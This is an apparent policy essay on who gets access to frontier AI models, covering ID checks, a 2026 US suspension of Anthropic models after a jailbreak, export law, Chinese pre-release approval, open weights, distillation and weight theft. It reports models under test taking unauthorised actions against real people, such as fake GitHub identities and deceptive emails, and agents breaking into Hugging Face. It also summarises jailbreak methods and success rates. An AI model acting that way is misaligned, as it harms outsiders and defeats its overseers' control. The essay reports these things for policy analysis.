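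Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to check IDs and selfies. Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs* reports that Anthropic may also create and store a template of a user's face geometry, which some jurisdictions treat as biometric data. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Persona holds the images, Anthropic does not copy them to its systems, and neither company uses them to train models. These limits are worthwhile, but users cannot change their faces if their face templates leak.

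Stored conversations may be even more sensitive. Larkfield's conversations would describe unrepaired weaknesses in hospital networks. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep their conversations in cloud storage that they control, while Anthropic continues to run automated safety checks. Until then, only some customers can avoid having Anthropic retain their conversations.

Rejected users have few rights. Anthropic lets approved users report wrongly blocked requests for its staff to review, and users can appeal against account bans (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. When OpenAI found a fault in its verification process, it removed access from the individual Blue users affected. It apologised, but they had to reapply with no guarantee of regaining access.

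OpenAI has some reason to be secretive, because an impostor could learn from a detailed explanation what to change. It could still tell applicants which broad requirement they had failed, have a second person review the decision and set a deadline for an answer. If the company made the mistake, it could restore access while it checked again, unless it had specific grounds to suspect the user.

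## Access decided by governments: early testing, approvals and export controls

Governments can override a developer's choice of who uses its models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department overrode Anthropic's choice for 18 days. Only ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order making early government testing of AI models voluntary.

### The order of 2 June

Under the White House order, Northmoor can ask the government whether Heron is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides whether Heron's hacking abilities cross the classified threshold. If they do, Northmoor can give the government up to 30 days of early access. The company and the government then choose the trusted partners together, aiming to protect critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

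R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* notes that the 30 days are down from 90. They cover only the first part of the wait, ending when trusted partners get the model. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have it before the public does.

The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing is weaker protection than it sounds. It prevents officials from interpreting the section on frontier models as a licensing power, but another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one of those powers.

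The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and judges models against it, with no outside validation. Many regulators both set and apply standards, but outsiders can usually at least read them.

### A rulebook that few have read

Officials completed the voluntary framework by the August deadline and discussed it with leading companies on 4 August. The order classifies the benchmark and threshold but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

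Outsiders know about Trump's AI framework only from leaks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. The framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models after their release. During the government's review, a developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access.

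That last condition could have been the most useful, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. But officials reportedly asked for models as close to release as possible, and by then a developer's staff may have used a model for months. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, wants developers to disclose any state-of-the-art system, whatever its stage of development. This would cover models used internally before release, but it would also involve the government in many experiments that never become products.

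Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* gives the best reason for secrecy: detailed tests of offensive hacking could guide attackers. This justifies hiding the test questions, but not which companies are eligible, who decides, how long the decision takes or how to contest it.

Secrecy also favours the companies consulted on the framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly saw a draft and sent joint comments, and the White House accepted their request to keep comparing versions of a model during development without interference. Smaller developers had no chance to comment. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that makers of open models fear customers will prefer "government-approved" closed ones. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports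 that a coalition of groups from left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted defenders. Three days later, a directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

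| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign nationals; Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 14 June | More than 100 security experts and executives ask the government to lift the restriction |
| 23 June | A customer, Legion LegalTech, sues |
| 26 June | Commerce allows Mythos 5 for more than 100 US organisations |
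| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so a rule barring access by foreigners led it to shut off access for Americans too. The rule also covered Anthropic's own staff, so a Canadian engineer on a work visa could not lawfully use a model she had helped to build.

Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and the chosen partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but did not mention Fable 5. So for a few days Mythos 5 was back in use and Fable 5 was not, even though Fable 5 had more safeguards. This made some sense, because Anthropic knew who was using Mythos 5, whereas anyone could open an account for Fable 5.

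Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" in daily talks with the government, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. When the controls ended, he announced that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The word "approve" fits awkwardly with the administration's own order, which had disclaimed any system of preclearance.

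### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Commerce gave Anthropic no details of its concern in the directive. The department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic writes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The model found several vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

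Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could produce the same exploit, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but a technical agency could repeat the comparison.

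The comparison matters because suspending a model prevents only the harm that attackers could not do without it. Suppose attackers could cause $500 million of damage in 18 days with a jailbroken Heron, but could cause $480 million with other models already on sale. Suspending Heron for those 18 days would prevent at most $20 million of damage and cost Northmoor $180 million in revenue, at $10 million a day. If the jailbreak instead unlocked hacking abilities that no other public model had, and the possible damage was $5 billion, the suspension would prevent about $4.5 billion of damage and easily justify the lost revenue.

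Officials may not have known on 12 June which case they were facing. The government has not published its reasoning, but a plausible argument for acting before finding out is that a working technique can spread online within hours, and Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. The law firm Mayer Brown doubts much of the legal theory, but its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave Commerce's concern about foreign military intelligence a factual basis.

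This is a decent argument for a suspension of two or three days, but it does not explain one of 18 days, because running the same requests on rival models takes little time.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, testers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI testing, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government took a model off the market while its own specialists thought highly of the model's existing safeguards.

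Nobody had an agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily others can find it

The Amazon technique would probably score low on the first two but high on the third, since it needed little more than a plain request. The proposal does not yet specify how to combine the scores. In my Heron example, almost everything depends on the first score, so a simple average would be misleading.

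### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Applying one to the use of an AI model was new.

The letter relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

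The second provision fits badly because it concerns particular countries, while the letter covered foreigners from every country. Commerce could reply that it could not know which foreign user might pass the model's abilities to Beijing. But that reasoning would extend a rule about a few countries to the whole world.

The larger problem is whether Anthropic exports anything when someone abroad types a question and gets an answer, since the user never receives the weights. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce treated remote use of cloud software as outside export law if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress has also been considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give Commerce authority over remote use. The bill would be largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that authority.

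To apply export rules to foreigners inside the United States, Commerce needed the idea of a "deemed export". Showing controlled technology to a foreign national in California can legally count as exporting it to her home country, but only if someone "releases" it to her. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's best argument, that a user could copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The essay's persuasive reply is that the possibility of laborious copying does not normally make something a release. Export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

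Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, raised similar objections in its lawsuit. Such challenges are hard to win because the 2018 Act exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary federal law on court review of agencies. A company generally has to show that Commerce exceeded its legal authority or violated the Constitution, and showing that a decision was unwise would probably not be enough.

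Except in an emergency, Commerce had a more orderly option. Mayer Brown suggests that it could publish a control with technical limits that every developer could read, using a temporary category that export rules keep for newly important items. Northmoor would then know before release whether Heron needed a licence.

### Fast decisions and fair ones

The June directive was issued quickly partly because few people had to agree to it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic had no hearing and no deadline for an answer.

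In a letter of 3 August published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), she and four other Democratic senators asked the administration for the missing procedure: notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, time limits and an appeal. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block releases and wants a statute to make the process transparent and fair.

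A formal process would not necessarily have been quicker. Under the emergency orders proposed in the FRONTIER Act, a developer could wait up to 40 days for a decision after a hearing, more than twice as long as the June suspension lasted. The better reform would separate the decision to issue an order from the decision to keep it in force. Commerce could act at once on limited evidence, but the order would lapse after, say, five days unless CAISI confirmed in writing that the jailbreak gave attackers something they could not get from other public models.

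Much of the harm from the loss of access to Mythos 5 in June fell on US allies, who had no say in the decision. The organisations that regained access on 26 June were American, and four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. A British hospital's software has the same flaws whether or not the US government trusts the hospital. Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner under the August framework.

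The senators warn that sudden restrictions will push customers towards Chinese models, and note that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. This is weak evidence, since investors may have been guessing, but the worry is reasonable because a bank that builds its fraud checks on Fable 5 has to plan for losing access, whereas it could keep running a Chinese model it had downloaded. AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reports a related warning from the security experts who wrote to the administration in June, that the directive could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. Agreeing in advance on a list of allied hospitals, utilities and security agencies that keep their access during a suspension would prevent some of this harm.

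### Government testers without a veto

Governments can learn about a model before release without controlling who uses it. In the United States, CAISI does this. It began this work in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, through agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI unreleased models as well, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then.

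CAISI has published only a few of its evaluations, including one in September 2025 of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models tested answered 8%. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so CAISI could run the models on its own servers without permission. CAISI depends on the developer for access to an unreleased American model.

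The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 systems. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to get around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. They got around the safeguards of every system they tested. This is evidence that safeguards can improve a great deal without becoming reliable.

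Testing carries its own risks. During cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, the institute gave models internet access and turned off key safety filters. Nolan reports that Mythos 5 then took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute traced the actions to a few connected behaviours and is now building tighter network controls and live monitoring. Governments that test dangerous models need safeguards at least as good as those they expect from developers.

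Neither body can block a release, and a good test result does not protect a developer from later government action. American and British government testers helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and none found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, but the department that houses CAISI still stopped the model three days after release. Developers have less reason to cooperate fully with testers if the results do not bind anyone, including the government.

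Officials can exert pressure without a veto. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, says access was to be approved customer by customer. OpenAI called this a "short-term step". The company was free to refuse, but the Commerce Department had just shut down its main rival's best models, and the government is also a large customer. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the August framework a "de facto licensing regime". The term is too strong for a framework that includes no formal power to refuse a model, but it describes fairly well what happened to GPT-5.6.

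### Controlling the computers instead

The United States can also restrict the chips needed to train models. Chinese laboratories that cannot import Nvidia's best chips have been able to use them in data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026 a US rule has required licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

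The legal basis is stronger than it was in June. Chips are physical goods, so the Commerce Department can attach conditions to their shipment without arguing that each remote session is an export.

The rule affects future models more than existing ones. With half as many chips, a four-month training run takes eight months. The Business Times reported in November that Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. The report relied on unnamed sources, and a company facing restrictions has reasons both to exaggerate and to play down their effect. The rule would not stop anyone from using the models Moonshot has already released. It also restricts useful and harmful models alike, because a laboratory needs the same chips to train a medical assistant as to train a hacking tool.

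### China's approval before release

Since August 2023, China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have required companies to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers almost any general chatbot. Research and internal company use are exempt if the public has no access.

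The company tests its service and submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials may also test the service themselves before the national office decides. They can send an application back, and the company cannot lawfully launch without the number they issue. The process is therefore much closer to a licence than to California's published frameworks, although the Chinese term translates as "filing". The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

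A 2024 technical document requires a service to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of at least 1,000 test questions. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. The limit on refusing permitted questions is a good idea that American rules lack. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many harmless requests, and nothing in US law discouraged this.

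However, the tests focus on content. The first risks on their list of 31 concern threats to state power and "core socialist values", and a model that declined political questions could pass even if it were very good at breaking into networks. A 90% pass rate is also far too low for catastrophic dangers, where one bad answer may be enough to cause the harm.

Chinese developers get an official decision before launch, which Anthropic did not get. But the same officials also decide what a chatbot may tell people about the government. A democratic country could make its decision before launch and avoid this censorship by limiting the assessment to a short, published list of dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

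### When a developer sets conditions for a government

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company tried to restrict the government's use of AI, a reversal of their usual roles. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might compromise national security.

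Courts have split over the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

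The Pentagon has a fair point about dependence. An army cannot plan around a tool that its supplier may alter or withdraw mid-operation, and voters did not elect Anthropic to decide how the country defends itself. But a company may normally decline to sell a service for a purpose it objects to, and the customer may go elsewhere. A national security directive from June already supports this remedy by encouraging agencies to buy from a diverse group of suppliers (Defense One, 2026). The majority's reasoning is also too broad, because every developer that trains and updates its own models can influence them.

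The dispute makes the events of June harder to judge. The administration was fighting Anthropic in court when Commerce stopped the company's two newest models by private letter without publishing its evidence. That looks like favouritism towards Anthropic's competitors. On the other hand, the complaint came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and Commerce lifted the controls in less than three weeks. OpenAI also had to hold back GPT-5.6 that month, although it received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's. Without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials treated the two companies differently because of their models or because of the companies themselves.

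## How long access restrictions last: open weights, copying and theft

If another developer publishes the weights of a model as good at hacking as Heron, Northmoor's restrictions will do little to stop a determined attacker. A criminal whose application Northmoor rejected can download the other model instead. A government order against Heron would have the same weakness.

Claude Mythos Preview kept its lead for about five months. Anthropic released it only to selected defenders in April 2026, and in late August the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which can also build complete exploits without human help. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue that the limited release gave defenders a head start, but accept that comparable models have now arrived.

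### Why nobody can recall published weights

If Z.ai deleted GLM-5.3 from its website, the copies other people have downloaded would remain on their computers. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore calls the risk of misuse from publishing a dangerous model persistent and irreversible.

Publication also removes most safeguards, because someone running a downloaded model can leave out the filters and often train away the refusals.

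Few people own hardware that can run the largest models, but renting it is cheap. AISI estimates that one attempt by the open model GLM-5.2 at a simulated attack on a company network cost $46, compared with about $85 for comparable closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run at home on a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year or less.

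### How far behind open models are

The research group Epoch AI combines results from several cybersecurity tests into one score. The open model GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). That put open models six to seven months behind on 16 October, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

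In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked for the first publicly available closed model to match each open model's score on an index of general ability. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind on 3 December.

Part of the difference between six months and three comes from when the gap was measured. A gap counted up to today grows every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind 29 days later. By the same reasoning, GLM-5.3 was only about five months behind in late August. Epoch AI also took its measurement before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were available.

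The two measurements also cover different abilities, but open models are not always further behind in cybersecurity than they are overall. CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, found that GLM-5.2, an open model published in June, matched a closed model from February on cyber tasks but only one from the previous December overall.

| Source | Date of measurement | Open model | Ability | Approximate gap |
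|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |

The measured gap between open and closed models can depend heavily on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark for finding known flaws. An earlier comparison of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, so the private results are probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar work.

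AISI has the best evidence of a trend in cybersecurity, because it ran its own tests in both years. It measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

### Working out a defender's head start

The time defenders have to spare before attackers catch up is

gap − (time to find flaws + time to fix them + time for users to install the fixes).

One example is a gap of 150 days, about as long as Mythos Preview's lead over GLM-5.3. For a browser, finding the flaws might take 14 days, since Anthropic and Mozilla took two weeks to find 22 flaws in Firefox with an earlier model. Fixing them might take 30 days. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Firefox now ships updates every week, so the table uses seven days for installation.

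The second column is for a hypothetical hospital system. Its maker takes 90 days to write a fix, which is the usual limit for keeping a reported flaw secret, and the hospital installs updates twice a year.

| Step | Browser | Hospital system |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaws | 14 days | 14 days |
| Fix them | 30 days | 90 days |
| Install the fixes | 7 days | up to 180 days |
| Total | 51 days | up to 284 days |
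| To spare with a 150-day gap | 99 days | none (up to 134 days late) |
| To spare with a 64-day gap | 13 days | none (up to 220 days late) |

The browser figures are optimistic. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, because some people are slow to update. Most software makers also have much less help than Mozilla. For about nine in ten of the Project Glasswing flaws that VulnCheck counted, the head start ended before a confirmed fix existed.

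A restriction can be worthwhile even if nobody repairs anything, because it delays the attacks. If an open model would let attackers cause an extra $100 million of damage a month, keeping it from them for five months would prevent $500 million of damage. Repairs made during those months would also reduce the damage after the restriction ends.

A restriction achieves almost nothing when attackers already have a good substitute, as was probably the case when Commerce suspended Fable 5 in June.

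### When the repair helps the attacker

A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested how quickly GLM-5.3 could use this information. They gave it only what was public when each of six Firefox versions came out, including fixes that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet sent to users. For all six versions, the model built a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer. It did so within 48 hours and for about $1,000 in computing per version.

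The weekly update is therefore sometimes too slow. If Mozilla publishes a fix in its code a week before shipping it, an attacker who needs two days to turn the fix into an exploit has five days to use it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship.

The $1,000 figure understates the difficulty of the attack. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including preparation, and a similar effort against Chrome failed. The model also needed a second, unpublished flaw to attack the most recent Firefox versions, and Mozilla has since repaired that flaw.

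Keeping the source code secret gives only partial protection. Anthropic gave 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, to Mythos Preview, and the model turned eight of them into complete attacks. Ament and colleagues have not tried this with open models, but they expect the threat to grow as those models improve.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also narrow the gap by distillation, which means training its own model on a closed model's answers. The rival does not obtain the closed model's weights this way, and it still needs a capable model of its own and the chips to train it.

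Sources disagree about how good the copies are. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 says that models built by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but can look comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true, citing GLM-5.1's cybersecurity skills as an example.

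A company that copies another company's model can also add its own training. Axios reported that Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 by having it practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. A company could therefore copy general programming skills from a public model that refuses to hack into its own model, then train that model to hack, even if access to the public model's hacking version were restricted.

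Distillation is hard to detect from a single account's activity. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of fewer than 700 per account. A busy honest customer could easily exceed that. Developers can look for patterns across accounts, check identities and show only summaries of a model's reasoning. But showing only summaries also gives outside researchers less evidence about how the model behaves.

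The US government has few ways to stop distillation. Its November rule on chips in foreign data centres limits copiers' access to the computing power they need, wherever their training data comes from. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could also cover distilled copies, but they would be very hard to enforce against a copy published in China.

### Stealing the weights

Theft would give a rival or a criminal the model itself, with safeguards as easy to remove as those of any open model. The thief might be an outside hacker, a government or an employee. OpenAI's July incident, in which agents compromised some of the company's own infrastructure, suggests that developers must also guard against the models they are testing.

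The weights are large, which makes them harder to steal. If Heron has a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, its weights take up a terabyte. A thief with an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them in a little over two hours. But Heron's answers to 10 million requests a day might total only 40 gigabytes. If Northmoor capped outgoing data at that amount, theft over the network would take at least 25 days and crowd out customers' answers, which someone should notice. The cap would not stop an employee from walking out with a disk, so Northmoor also needs to limit who can reach the machines.

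*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, judged that developers could not yet reliably stop the most capable states from stealing weights if those states made it a top priority. A restriction might therefore keep a model from criminals but not from a foreign intelligence service.

California lets each company decide how strongly to protect unreleased weights. The security conditions in the leaked US testing framework reportedly apply only during the government's review. The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to protect weights until they publish or delete them, but it exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This exemption is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model.

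### For and against publishing weights

Open weights let an organisation run a model on its own machines, so no data goes to the developer and no supplier can change or withdraw the model. Competition also lowers prices, as the cost of GLM-5.2 shows. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked, used GLM-5.2 for defence.

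Researchers can examine an open model's internals and test it without the developer's permission, but the weights alone do not reveal how the developer trained it. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases and found that none supplied the information about data that the standard definition of open source requires.

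Mozilla also describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers diagnosing cassava disease on phones with no signal. Both are good examples of what open models make possible, but neither needs a model that can break into networks, so a rule aimed only at the most dangerous models would not affect them.

The argument for restricting access is that a mistake cannot be undone and may harm people who never chose to use the model. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers of formidable open-weight models and calls Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to US national security.

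An American ban on open models would achieve little at present. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December by Raschka's measure, compared with 93 days for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Ergo disappeared, attackers could use Kimi, which is stronger, and American companies that wanted an open model would have to do the same. A ban would matter more if an American developer planned to publish a model well ahead of Kimi. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban this summer and decided against it, and the August testing framework reportedly places no restrictions on open models after release.

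### Delays, early tests and filtered data

As a compromise, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened the model's safeguards and let selected security partners use it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic. The first search of Firefox alone took about two weeks, so a delay of that length would leave no time to fix anything. Based on the browser figures above, a delay would have to last at least 51 days to be of much use.

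The safeguards did not hold up well either. Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests using simple techniques, which failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's researchers had a similar experience. They described their Firefox attacks as a security exercise and met no refusals from Z.ai or any other company hosting the model. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers asked again. None of these testers had to retrain a model, so an attacker may not need to modify an open model to misuse it.

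Removing dangerous material before training works better, at least in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of a small model's training data. Filtering did not noticeably harm the model's other abilities, and 10,000 steps of further training on the subject failed to teach it. But the model could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a prompt or through a search tool. Filtering would probably help less with hacking, which relies on the same skills as ordinary programming. A developer could more easily leave out the special hacking practice that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3.

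Testing a model before its weights are published is also practical. In July, CAISI (2026) and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 several days before its weights were due. CAISI reported that the model scored 32% on a test of building exploits, ahead of GLM-5.2. The assessment gave defenders some warning, but neither institute could have delayed the release.

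Such tests should include the changes an attacker would make. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version of the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version fell below its threshold for high capability. A regulator could require the same exercise and compare the result with the best model already available to download. The developer could publish the new model at once if it added little danger, but if it added a lot, the developer could give defenders access first and wait until they had repaired the most important software. For Kimi and GLM, only the Chinese government could impose that wait, and its pre-release tests focus on the political content of a model's answers.

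## Interoperability between AI products

A company that has downloaded an open model can connect it to any software it owns. To put the model on other people's phones or in their messaging apps, it still needs permission from the few large companies that control those platforms. A customer who rents a closed model may lose everything the service has gathered about the business if they leave.

"Interoperability" can refer to three remedies. Platform access requires a company to let rival AI products use its functions or data. Portability lets users take their data and history to another service. A common protocol is an agreed message format that lets one company's agent use another's tools. The first two are legal duties in the EU, while companies adopt protocols by choice.

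| Arrangement | Who must open what | To whom | Terms | Security limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android order | Google: 11 phone features | AI services that users install | Free, and as effective as Google's own access | Certification for five features |
| Search-data order | Google: anonymised searches and clicks | Search engines and chatbots with search | Cost plus a reasonable return | Anonymisation, audits, exclusion of high-risk companies |
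| WhatsApp order | Meta: its interface for businesses | General-purpose AI assistants | Free during the investigation | Those in Meta's earlier terms |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Any company: personal data the user provided | The user, or another service where feasible | Free | Must not harm other people's rights |
| EU Data Act | Cloud providers: customers' data | The customer or a new provider | No switching charges from 12 January 2027 | Trade secrets and security |
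| Agent protocols | Nobody | Whoever the owner admits | The owner decides | The owner decides |

### Android and the rival assistants

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses need to reach customers. Article 6(7) requires them to give rivals free access to the operating-system features their own services use. According to the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, the article binds Google for Android, Apple for iOS and iPadOS, and Microsoft for Windows. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) calls the Android case the first use of the article for AI services.

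The European Commission opened this case and one on search data on 27 January 2026, according to its *Commission opens proceedings to assist Google* (2026). Both led to binding decisions on 16 July. The Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that this procedure specifies how a gatekeeper must comply and does not judge whether it already has, so it involves no fine. However, under the DMA, a gatekeeper that ignores the resulting decision can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

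Suppose an Android user asks an assistant that competes with Google's Gemini to order "the usual" from a takeaway. The assistant has to detect its wake word, work out which restaurant the user means, operate the delivery app and keep running when the screen turns off. If Android reserves any one of these abilities for Gemini, the competing assistant cannot complete the task. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on AI services says that Gemini had almost exclusive access to many of them on Android, which about 60% of European mobile users use.

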